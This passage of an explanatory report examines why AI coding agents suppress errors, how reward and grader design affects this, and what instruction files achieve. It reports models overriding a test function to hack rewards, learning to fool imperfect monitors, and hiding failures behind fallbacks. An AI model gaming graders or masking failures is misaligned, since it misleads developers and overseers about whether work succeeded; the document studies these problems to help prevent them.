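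Their own experiment used 112 bugs and the tests the original developers had added with their fixes. Claude Opus 4.7's repairs stopped the crash in 90.2 per cent of cases and passed the developers' tests in 60.7 per cent. Of the repairs that stopped the crash, 32.7 per cent failed those tests, compared with 43.7 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.0. The projects' earlier tests did little to distinguish good repairs from bad ones, since 94.6 per cent of Opus 4.7's repairs passed them.

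Even when a repair behaves differently from the correct program, it isn't necessarily wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 repairs that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Generated tests showed that 260 of them behaved differently from the human fix. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

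## Designing rewards under which suppression does not pay

Task designers can put most of these checks into the grader, the program that runs the tests and computes the reward. But a model trained on that reward adapts to it. If a test exposes a handler that suppresses errors, the model may learn to write handlers the test doesn't reach. For each change to the reward, designers have to work out how it changes the reward for suppressing errors and what the model could do instead.

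### Hidden tests of values and failures

A single test that the handler fails makes suppression worthless under an all-or-nothing reward, but under a pass-rate reward the kind of test matters. The broken CSV function fails test 4, the comparison with 12.5, with or without its handler, so adding that test doesn't change how many tests the handler gains and only increases the reward for a real fix. A failure-path test that the original code passes does reduce the handler's gain, because the handler makes the code fail it. With tests 1 to 5, the handler has a net gain of one test. Adding test 9, which makes the file unreadable, cuts that gain to zero.

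Failure-path tests also catch a needless handler around a correct calculation, which ordinary value tests don't. But paying a model to raise exceptions creates a new shortcut:

```python
def average_price(path):
    open(path)
    raise ValueError("bad price")
```

This function passes the failure-path tests for a missing file (test 5), an unreadable file (test 9) and a bad price (test 7) without averaging anything. The designer can prevent this shortcut by scoring value tests and failure-path tests separately and multiplying the scores. In the table, V is the share of value tests (3, 4 and 6) that a version passes, and F is the share of failure-path tests (5, 7 and 9) that it passes.

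| Version of `average_price` | V | F | Mean of V and F | V × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column name, no handler | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Wrong column name, broad handler | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Always raises an exception | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right column name, broad handler | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right column name, no handler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product is 0 for code that hides every failure or raises an exception every time. But on a hard task every attempt may score 0, and then the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

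Logging the error and continuing wouldn't change these scores. The model is more likely to adapt by reporting the failures that the tests cover and hiding the rest. If the function uses the right column name and returns 0.0 when it catches a `TypeError`, it passes all six tests but gives a false average for a file with a truncated row. Keeping the tests hidden and varying the injected failure from task to task makes this harder, because the model can't predict which failure it has to report.

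Hidden tests also have to match the instructions. If a task doesn't say what should happen when a file is missing, a test that requires `FileNotFoundError` may fail a reasonable alternative. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team built an AI judge that explores the repository, runs commands and decides whether the tests fit the stated task. The best version had an F1 score of 81 per cent on that question when compared with human labels. Training on tasks that passed the judge improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

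### Rewards for code that merely runs

Some rewards give credit directly for stability. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives partial credit for valid syntax, running stably and producing output, even if the answer is wrong. It does so because an all-or-nothing reward gives the same zero to a program with a syntax error and to one that computes the right answer but doesn't print it. This is a real problem, but a handler that catches every error and prints 0 would make a crashing program run stably and produce output, so it could get the partial credit without solving any of the task.

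A grader can also suppress errors itself:

```python
def grade(solution, tests):
    passed = 0
    for test in tests:
        try:
            test(solution)
        except AssertionError:
            continue
        except Exception as err:
            logging.warning("problem in test: %s", err)
        passed += 1
    return passed / len(tests)
```

The last handler keeps one faulty test from ending the run. But after the log message, execution continues to `passed += 1`, so every crash counts as a pass. If tests 1 to 5 took the function as an argument, the original `average_price`, with its wrong column name and no handler, would score 5 out of 5. Moving `passed += 1` into an `else` block fixes the bug, because Python runs that block only when the `try` block raises no exception.

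No published training report seems to describe a designer making exactly this mistake. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a similar case in which the model supplied the faulty grader. The coding environment called a function named `run_tests()` to evaluate each solution, and a solution could replace it by defining a function with the same name. Some replacements printed the test values instead of checking them. Others compared values with a helper that raised no exception when the values differed.

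A grader is safer if it counts the tests that ran to the end and passed, instead of looking for an absence of errors. Before training, the designer can also run the grader on solutions known to be bad, such as functions that are empty, always return the default or always raise an exception. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues describe a manual version called "reward hardening", in which human experts try to get past the graders. They report that several rounds uncovered many gaps in ordinary tests and significantly reduced false passes, but they give no figures.

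### Graders of code quality

SWE-1.5 is a coding model that Cognition released in October 2025. Teo and colleagues write that when tests are the only reward, models have no incentive to write good code, and they list "excessive try-catch blocks" among the results. They combined tests with rubrics (lists of criteria) for code quality and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser.

A shorter product announcement, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), claims that the model writes fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks. Neither post reports handler counts from before and after the change, or a comparison with a version of SWE-1.5 trained without the rubrics. According to the research post, the training was also relatively small in scale, and later models should show much stronger effects on code quality. The posts are good evidence that a developer attributed suppression to test-only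 rewards, but weak evidence that quality graders fixed it.

Another company, Cosine, describes a similar effort in *Training Against Slop* (2026). Its reward penalizes working code for unnecessary complexity, duplication, dead code and departures from the surrounding project's conventions. Cosine reports a gain of 5.6 percentage points, from about 20 per cent, on its own benchmark, but doesn't measure exception handling. The penalty for departing from local conventions could even encourage broad handlers in a project already full of them.

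Taking a few points off passing solutions also does little to discourage suppression where it matters most, on tasks the model can't otherwise solve. Suppose a passing solution gets a reward of 1 and a quality grader takes off 0.1 for a bad handler. On a hard task where two of eight solutions pass by suppressing an error and six crash, the rewards are 0.9 and 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the two passing solutions still get an advantage of +1.73, the same as with no penalty. On an easy task where four solutions are clean and four contain a needless handler, the rewards are 1 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The small penalty can therefore remove needless handlers from code the model could already write, but the grader has to score suppression as a failure to discourage it on the hard tasks.

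The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards on running the code and, where possible, rewarding secondary qualities only when the code is correct. This prevents tidy but wrong code from earning points. But if code that suppresses an error passes weak tests, it qualifies for the quality reward too.

A linter is the quality grader that takes the least compute. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses Pylint's 0-to-10 score as a reward and fixes the Pylint version and rules so that the standard doesn't change during training. This reward should discourage bare and broad handlers, but a model could recover the points by naming a few exception types and still returning the same default value.

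*Beyond Passing Tests* found that automated quality signals encourage this kind of gaming, and that some models trained on them ended up writing trivial code. In its own experiments, which did not use reinforcement learning, models revised their code in response to a static analyser. The analyser then flagged fewer problems, but an AI judge rated the revised code lower for every model. Correctness on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, dropped by up to 9.94 percentage points, although there was no clear drop on newer contest problems.

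AI judges that only read the code have a similar weakness. In *The Verification Horizon*, models trained on web page tasks with such a judge wrote increasingly verbose code to raise their scores. A judge that watched the pages being used, including clicks and form entries, didn't have this problem. The equivalent for error handling is to make an operation fail and check what the caller receives. That check is much harder to satisfy with a comment or a well-worded log message.

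### Penalising or discarding flagged handlers

A designer can also use an AI judge to flag exception handlers that suppress errors, and penalise solutions that contain flagged handlers. In an invented example, a model writes 100 passing solutions with exception handlers, and 30 of them suppress an error. The judge catches 18 of those 30 and wrongly flags 14 of the other 70.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
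|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses an error | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Sound handler | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 32 penalised solutions, 14 (about 44 per cent) were sound. The model gets no explanation with the penalty, which falls on 60 per cent of suppressing handlers and 20 per cent of sound ones, and it can avoid the penalty entirely by writing no handlers. It may then stop writing the retry and the web server's outermost handler too. The other 12 suppressing solutions keep their full reward, so training favours whatever forms of suppression the judge tends to miss.

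If a pass earns 1, a crash earns 0 and a flag subtracts L, a suppressing solution earns 1 − 0.6L on average and one with a sound handler earns 1 − 0.2L. Suppression scores worse than a crash only when L exceeds about 1.67. At that level, a correct solution with a sound handler earns 0.67 on average, while a correct solution without one earns 1, so the model has an incentive to leave the handler out. Failure-path tests that require the handler would counteract this, because the model would lose points by omitting it.

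As the penalty makes suppression rarer, a larger share of the penalties also falls on sound code. If only 5 of the 100 solutions suppressed errors, the same judge would flag 3 of them and 19 sound ones, so 86 per cent of the 22 penalties would be mistaken. A designer who tracked only the number of flags might conclude that suppression was still common.

Discarding the flagged solutions is gentler, because the training system drops them before it computes the update. Sound code that is flagged by mistake then doesn't affect the update, but it isn't punished either. In the example, 68 solutions would remain and 12 of them, about 18 per cent, would suppress errors. But this method doesn't discourage the model from suppressing errors, and it gives more weight to each case the judge misses. If two of eight solutions pass by suppression and the judge removes one, the other's advantage rises from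 +1.73 to +2.45. The total push towards suppression is still smaller, because only one such solution is left.

### Experiments with imperfect monitors

Wong and colleagues tested penalties and discarding on the `run_tests()` loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO on 992 exercises from the programming site LeetCode, and repeated each setup ten times. A solution earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for being valid Python. The instructions named `run_tests()` but didn't tell the model to replace it. Without a monitor, the model learned to replace it in all ten runs.

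The researchers then added a monitor, either a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) or an AI judge (Qwen3 235B) that read the solution. When a flag from the monitor only subtracted points, most runs still learned the hack. To measure how the training affected coding performance, the researchers tested the models with the loophole closed. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than before training, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Models trained in an environment without the loophole improved much more.

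The model had learned to write solutions that the monitors misjudged. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes worked as well or better, even when they were right only 70 per cent of the time, because random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. The hypothetical judge above also makes its mistakes at random, so a real judge with the same accuracy would probably do worse.

Wong and colleagues work out the payoff for a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time and takes away 3 points. The hack then earns

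0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the model solves 35 per cent of the problems. The same arithmetic gives 0.2 + 3p for an honest attempt when the model solves a share p. At the 20 per cent the model started with, this is also 0.8, so honesty would have had no advantage.

This fits their finding that easier problems reduce hacking. When the researchers switched to training problems that the model could initially solve 49 per cent of the time, only 60 per cent of the unmonitored runs learned the hack, and they learned it later. To reduce suppression, a designer could similarly wait until the model has improved before introducing tasks it almost never solves, since an exception handler is most likely to be the only way to earn a reward on those tasks.

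A stronger judge also helped. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had performed similarly on a fixed set of examples before training. A good score on a benchmark like TRACE therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will work well as part of a reward.

Small or rarely applied penalties did not stop the hack. But with the harshest version, which doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's suspicion score, 40 per cent of the runs collapsed and the model returned only wrong answers. Discarding solutions flagged by the judge did not help, and some runs still learned the hack when solutions flagged by the probe were discarded.

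Results were more promising in an earlier round of the work, which used three runs per method and half as many training steps. A penalty based on a probe prevented the hack in all three runs. With a perfect monitor, which had the correct label for every solution, the hacking rate was about 0 per cent with penalties and 0.9 per cent with discarding, and coding performance did not suffer. The difference between the two rounds is a reason to distrust a reward change that has been tried only a few times.

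These results apply to error suppression only by analogy. Overwriting the test function was always wrong in this environment, and the researchers could identify every case by running the real tests. Whether an exception handler is sound depends on the specification, so handlers are harder to judge, and the designer has no equally reliable labels for checking the judge. The experiments also used only one small model. Even so, Wong and colleagues found no method that removed the hacking completely without some loss of performance, and they conclude that monitoring doesn't replace careful environment design.

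### A penalty for looking up the answer

The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* produced much better results against a different target, agents looking up existing solutions. It searched the record of each attempt for signs of this, such as searching for the original pull request, opening the official changes or querying commit hashes. When it found one, the training system applied a token-level penalty. AI reviewers regularly examined new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the list of patterns.

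Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed the tests and triggered the monitor fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The overall pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so the better model would have looked worse on pass rate alone. However, any pass that did not trigger the monitor counted as clean, including any that used a shortcut the monitor missed.

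None of the listed patterns covered exception handlers, and a list like this would work less well for them. Opening the official fix is nearly always illegitimate in these tasks, and it leaves a distinctive command in the record. `except Exception` is just as easy to detect, but it can also appear in sound code. A token-level penalty might still be useful because the training system could apply it only to the handler's lines, but it wouldn't correct the judge's mistakes about which handlers deserve it.

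### Measuring handlers after a reward change

No training report from 2026 seems to give the number of exception handlers before and after a change to the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers the training of Xiaomi's model of the same name, has a section on reward hacking, but it focuses on agents that download a published fix. The countermeasures were training examples made from observed hacks, changes to the environments, adversarial screening and audits during training.

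In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then compared the code the copies wrote. They repeated this at several points in a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely than earlier ones when those preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted, on average across 14 coding evaluations.

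The comparison covered defensive coding, a compact way of writing loops, and the use of double quotation marks. The published average combines all three, so it doesn't show how much the error handling changed. But if models adjust their defensive code to suit the grader they expect, a penalty for handlers could change the code they write in training more than the code they write for users. A developer who tries such a penalty should therefore also count handlers, and test them with injected failures, on ordinary work unlike the training tasks.

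## What developers complain about, and what instructions to coding agents achieve

The best-known complaint about error suppression is a post by Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI. He wrote on 9 October 2025 that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. He suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause, but said he didn't know what AI companies were doing during that training.

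Karpathy's follow-up post showed a Python function that divides a by b with an absurd number of checks. Some readers took it for ordinary output, but Karpathy explained in the Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, that the code was an exaggerated joke, so it isn't evidence of what models normally write.

Some of the joke's faults are realistic, though. One check returns infinity whenever the dividend, a, is more than half the largest float Python can store, so dividing 10³⁰⁸ by 10 gives infinity instead of 10³⁰⁷. Another returns "not a number" if the divisor, b, is very close to zero. The commenter criemen noticed that this check makes division by zero impossible, so later protection against it is useless.

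### The case for cautious code

Several people in the thread on frontpage defended defensive code. constantcrying argued that such checks are necessary when the code is critical, the programmer knows nothing about the two numbers, and the caller may not catch an exception. cess11 wrote that mature commercial code usually looks like this, with handlers for many edge cases and an even larger set of unit tests. Dipongkor and colleagues found that AI-written handlers often lack such tests.

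eru gave a more specific case. Someone who is copying files from a failing hard drive wants to save as many as possible, so one unreadable file shouldn't stop the program. orisho replied that the function that copies a file should still raise the exception, and that the function above it should catch the exception and move on:

```python
def back_up_all(paths):
    failed = []
    for path in paths:
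        try:
            back_up(path)
        except OSError as err:
            failed.append((path, err))
    return failed
```

The caller receives a list of the files that failed, so a backup with ten missing files doesn't look complete. A misspelt variable name inside `back_up` still stops the program, because a `NameError` is not an `OSError`. eru agreed that this was cleaner. orisho complained that models tend to avoid raising errors at all and turn real failures into warnings.

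### Local failures and local defences

The most detailed criticism comes from an experienced Python developer who created the web framework Flask. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, argues that a model tends to notice a failure in one place and add a defence in that same place, when the real fault is elsewhere. Suppose a shop's program sometimes marks an order as shipped without recording the date. The function that estimates the delivery date then crashes, and an agent might repair it like this:

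```python
def delivery_date(order):
    shipped = order.get("shipped_on") or date.today()
    return shipped + timedelta(days=3)
```

The crash is gone, but the customer now sees a delivery date that is always three days away. Ronacher would prefer to make the faulty record impossible to write, for example by having the function that marks an order as shipped require a date. He finds that models rarely write such code, even with a lot of steering. When they do, they still add handlers for errors that can no longer happen.

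Ronacher is especially worried about automated loops, in which another program keeps giving the agent work after it would normally have stopped. If every round adds one small defence, the code becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. But loops have worked well for him in translating a program into another language, and he also recommends them for performance experiments and security scans.

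Bill Mill quotes the passage in a note also called *The Coming Loop* (2026) and says it matches his experience. He prefers a tool that shows him each step, because he more often notices when the agent makes a local change where the problem needs a global one.

Three months later, Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, criticised the code OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote for him. One unattended experiment ran for 35 hours and added about 75,000 lines without producing anything he valued. He complained about unreadable formatting and unexplained numbers but not about exception handling. The newer model may suppress fewer errors, or he may have had worse problems to write about.

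### What suppression costs developers

A suppressed error delays the discovery of a bug. Suppose an agent writes a function that looks up how much a customer owes and returns 0 on any database error. If the function misspells the table name, every customer appears to owe nothing. A test with a customer who has paid in full will still pass, and the company may not notice the bug until it stops sending reminders. In the thread on frontpage, mewpmewp2 describes this kind of problem as constant, with handlers that fail silently or return mock data and systems that later misbehave in subtler ways.

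Suppressing errors can also remove the information an exception would give. ziml77, who writes scripts that move data between systems, wants to use `config["foo"]` for a required setting because the exception names the missing setting and the traceback shows the line where it failed. ziml77 objects to code that instead calls `config.get("foo")`, checks for `None`, prints a message and returns `False`. If the caller doesn't check for `False`, the program continues without the setting.

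Suppression can also make an experiment worthless. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic using the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. Agents given such a task usually add a simpler method in case the first one fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. A developer who looks only at the groups may not know which method produced them. Goedecke has seen Claude Code, Codex and Copilot add such fallbacks.

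The effect on a measurement can be large. In an invented example, a new spam detector catches 95 per cent of spam when it works, and the keyword search behind it catches 70 per cent. If the new detector crashes on four messages out of five, the combined program catches

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75 per cent.

The developer might conclude that the idea hardly improves on keywords and drop it, even though the only problem is a crash that nobody saw. Counting how often the fallback runs would reveal the crash immediately.

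Goedecke considers fallbacks less harmful in changes to an existing product, because developers can remove them before submitting the change. But finding them takes time. On frontpage, simonw complained that defensive code is harder to review and full of paths that have never run, so nobody knows how they behave. jampekka had seen models check the same value for `None` repeatedly, until the models themselves had trouble reading the code.

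### What the complaints can establish

These reports show that developers encounter suppression in several widely used tools and lose time to it, but not how often it happens, because people who are satisfied with an agent's error handling have little reason to post about it and few of the complaints include the prompt. In the same thread, freehorse wrote that milder versions of Karpathy's joke are common in practice when a prompt emphasises exception handling.

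The reports are also less independent than they look. Ronacher quotes Karpathy, Mill quotes Ronacher, and the Hacker News commenters were responding to Karpathy's post. Many of these people blame reinforcement learning, but they can't see how the models were trained, so their agreement is weak evidence about the cause.

Developers disagree about which models are worst. iagooar had the problem with Claude models but never with GPT-5, whereas Goedecke says OpenAI's Codex has it too. These differences are hard to interpret. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer's account of working with GPT 5.5 and 5.6, warns against generalising from one person's experience, because developers have different code, languages, tools and instructions.

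### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

Both companies offer wording to discourage error suppression, which suggests that they have seen it too. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends a prompt for the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its error-handling instructions include "do not add broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks" and tell the model to pass errors on or make them visible instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* contains the same rule.

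A "success-shaped" fallback looks like a normal result, such as the 0.0 from `average_price` or the "ok" from `save_order`. A second rule forbids returning early on invalid input without logging the problem or notifying someone. This rule alone would allow a function to log the error and return 0.0, so the first rule matters more.

OpenAI also tells the model in the prompt to keep going until it has finished the task and to make reasonable assumptions if details are missing, which could work against both rules. A model might treat a default value as a reasonable assumption. But the prompt does allow the model to stop, explain the obstacle and ask the user a question, which is the right response when a program needs a data column that doesn't exist.

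Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* treats the problem as one of unnecessary code. It offers a sample instruction for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to over-engineer. The instruction tells the model not to add error handling, fallbacks or checks for situations that can't happen, and to trust the program's own code and check data only where it enters the system from users or outside services.

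The two companies' rules therefore cover different cases:

| Situation | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The program checks its own value for `None` three times | Doesn't mention it | Leave out the checks |
| A broad handler covers an internal calculation that can't fail | Leave out the handler | Leave out the handler |
| An outside service is down and the function returns placeholder data | Report the error instead | Doesn't settle it, because this failure can happen |

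A developer who worries about trusting test results needs the last row most, so Anthropic's rule isn't enough by itself.

Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude can concentrate too much on passing tests. It suggests instructing the model to write a solution that works for all valid inputs, and to tell the user about incorrect tests or infeasible tasks instead of working around them. But the suggested instructions also call for a "robust" solution, which could lead a model to add more exception handlers. Listing the failures that the program has to survive would be clearer.

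### A short instruction for an agent

Developers can put such rules in an instruction file, a text file that the agent receives along with each task. Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, and Codex uses `AGENTS.md`. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends moving prompt instructions into `AGENTS.md` once they work, so that developers don't have to repeat them.

According to the OpenAI prompting guide, Codex looks for these files in the user's settings folder and in each folder from the top of the project down to the one where it is working. It adds them near the start of the conversation, and files from deeper folders override earlier ones. A project can therefore have a general rule about errors and a different one for, for example, its web server's folder.

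This instruction covers the main points:

```text
Error handling

- Catch an exception only where the program can respond to it usefully, for
  example by retrying a download or asking the user for another value. Name
  the exception type and keep the try block short.
- Let all other exceptions reach the caller, especially those caused by
  mistakes in our own code. We need the traceback to find the mistake.
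- Check data from users, files and outside services when it arrives. Reject
  bad data with an error that names the problem.
- Use a fallback only if the task or the documentation asks for one. Mark the
  result so that the caller can recognise it as a fallback.
- The outermost handler of the server may catch everything. It must log the
  error and return status 500.
- If you can't complete the task without inventing data, stop and explain why.
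- At the end, list every handler and fallback you added.
```

The wording follows Anthropic's general recommendations to tell the model what to do, not only what to avoid, and to give reasons. The second item, for example, explains why the traceback matters. The reviewer can start with the final list but should compare it with the actual changes, since the agent may leave something out.

The rule about marking fallbacks would produce code like this:

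```python
def exchange_rate(currency):
    try:
        return Rate(download_rate(currency), current=True)
    except TimeoutError:
        return Rate(last_known_rate(currency), current=False)
```

A web page could then show the older rate with a note, while a payment system could reject it. A test can check the `current` field, which it couldn't do if the function returned only a number.

### Whether the instructions work

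Developers report mixed results from telling agents not to suppress errors. On frontpage, ziml77 said that instructions to use exceptions "only help so much". iagooar had a rule telling the model to let the program crash, but Claude didn't always follow it. isoprophlex estimated that a good 10 per cent of their instruction file was about this one habit. CGamesPlay was more positive, and had turned Eric Lippert's essay "Vexing Exceptions", which sorts exceptions into four categories, into guidelines for the agent. Goedecke mentions a claim on Reddit that repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times works.

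These are all impressions, and none comes from comparing the same tasks with and without the instruction. The two companies also give no figure for the effect of their error-handling rules. OpenAI reports that it tuned its whole prompt against internal tests of correctness, quality and other goals, but that doesn't show how much the rule about fallbacks contributed.

Glyph, a programmer, argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that continually adding to instruction files "just doesn't work". He blames "context rot", the tendency of models to perform worse as their input grows. He recommends adding an automatic test for each error a model makes instead. For exception handling, this could be a linter rule, but a test that makes an operation fail is better, because an agent can satisfy a linter without fixing the handler.

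A team can measure an instruction's effect on its own code by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the instruction, making an operation fail in each finished program, and counting how many programs hide the failure. The sample has to be fairly large. If 12 of 30 programs hid the failure without the instruction and 6 of 30 with it, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one such experiment in eight even if the instruction had no effect.

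### A second pass over the changes

Another approach is to have the agent review its changes after finishing. While writing the code, the model has to solve the task and follow every instruction at once, but in a second pass it can look for one kind of mistake. CGamesPlay's experience on frontpage supports this. When the agent still wrote error handling that CGamesPlay disagreed with, CGamesPlay asked about it, and the agent put the exception into one of the four categories and usually rewrote the code.

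A request for a second pass could be:

```text
Review the changes since the last commit. For every handler, default value and
fallback, give the file and line, the failures it covers, and what the caller
receives after each failure. Where the caller receives an invented value that
the task doesn't ask for, raise an error that names the problem instead. Then
run the tests and list any that now fail. Don't fix those tests yet.
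```

For the version of `average_price` with the broad handler, the agent should report that the caller receives 0.0 when a column name is misspelt, a file is missing or a price is unreadable. The last sentence of the request matters because removing the handler makes some tests fail, and an agent that immediately tried to fix them might add another handler.

Anthropic recommends asking Claude to check its work before finishing and claims that this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work and may waste time if asked to check again. This exception concerns general checks, so asking specifically about fallbacks may still be worthwhile. Anthropic also describes splitting the draft, review and revision into separate requests so that the developer can inspect each result.

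A second pass can repeat the first one's misjudgement because the agent's account of its work may mislead the reviewing model, as it did the AI judges in TRACE. It is probably better to review the changes in a new session that includes the task but not the agent's explanation. A person still has to decide whether the remaining fallbacks are right for the users.

### Code that crashes on ordinary bad input

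An instruction to fail fast can also lead an agent to leave out error handling that the program needs. Suppose a user types "12,50" into a price field, with a comma instead of a point. Python's `float` raises a `ValueError`, and if the agent has written no exception handlers, the user gets a server error instead of a request to correct the price. The instruction above therefore includes checks on incoming data. The missing checks in Li and colleagues' Java study show that this is a real risk.

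Whether a program should stop can also depend on parts of the system that the agent hasn't read. Brooker (2025) discusses copies of a database that receive updates they don't understand. Letting a copy skip such an update and continue may be worthwhile for some databases, but it would corrupt the data in others. Suppose x is 0 and y is 5, and the database sends the update "add 1 to x", then "if x is 1, add x to y". A copy that applies both ends with x = 1 and y = 6. If a copy skips only the first, x stays 0, so the second update's condition isn't met and y stays 5, leaving both values wrong. Brooker concludes that error handling is a property of the whole system, which a short rule in an instruction file can't fully describe.

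Stopping also does less damage if something outside the failed component limits the consequences. *Robust Software Isn't About Error Handling* discusses a bug at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, in which a program stopped because an array was too small. The essay argues that the fault lay in the overall system, which could not cope with a mistake in the code. Its suggested remedies include trying a new configuration on a small part of the system first and designing the component so that its failure causes a smaller outage.

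A team that tells its agents to let exceptions through should therefore test ordinary bad input as well as internal faults. For the price field, one test would submit "12,50" and check that the application asks for a correction, and another would break the database connection and check that it returns status 500.
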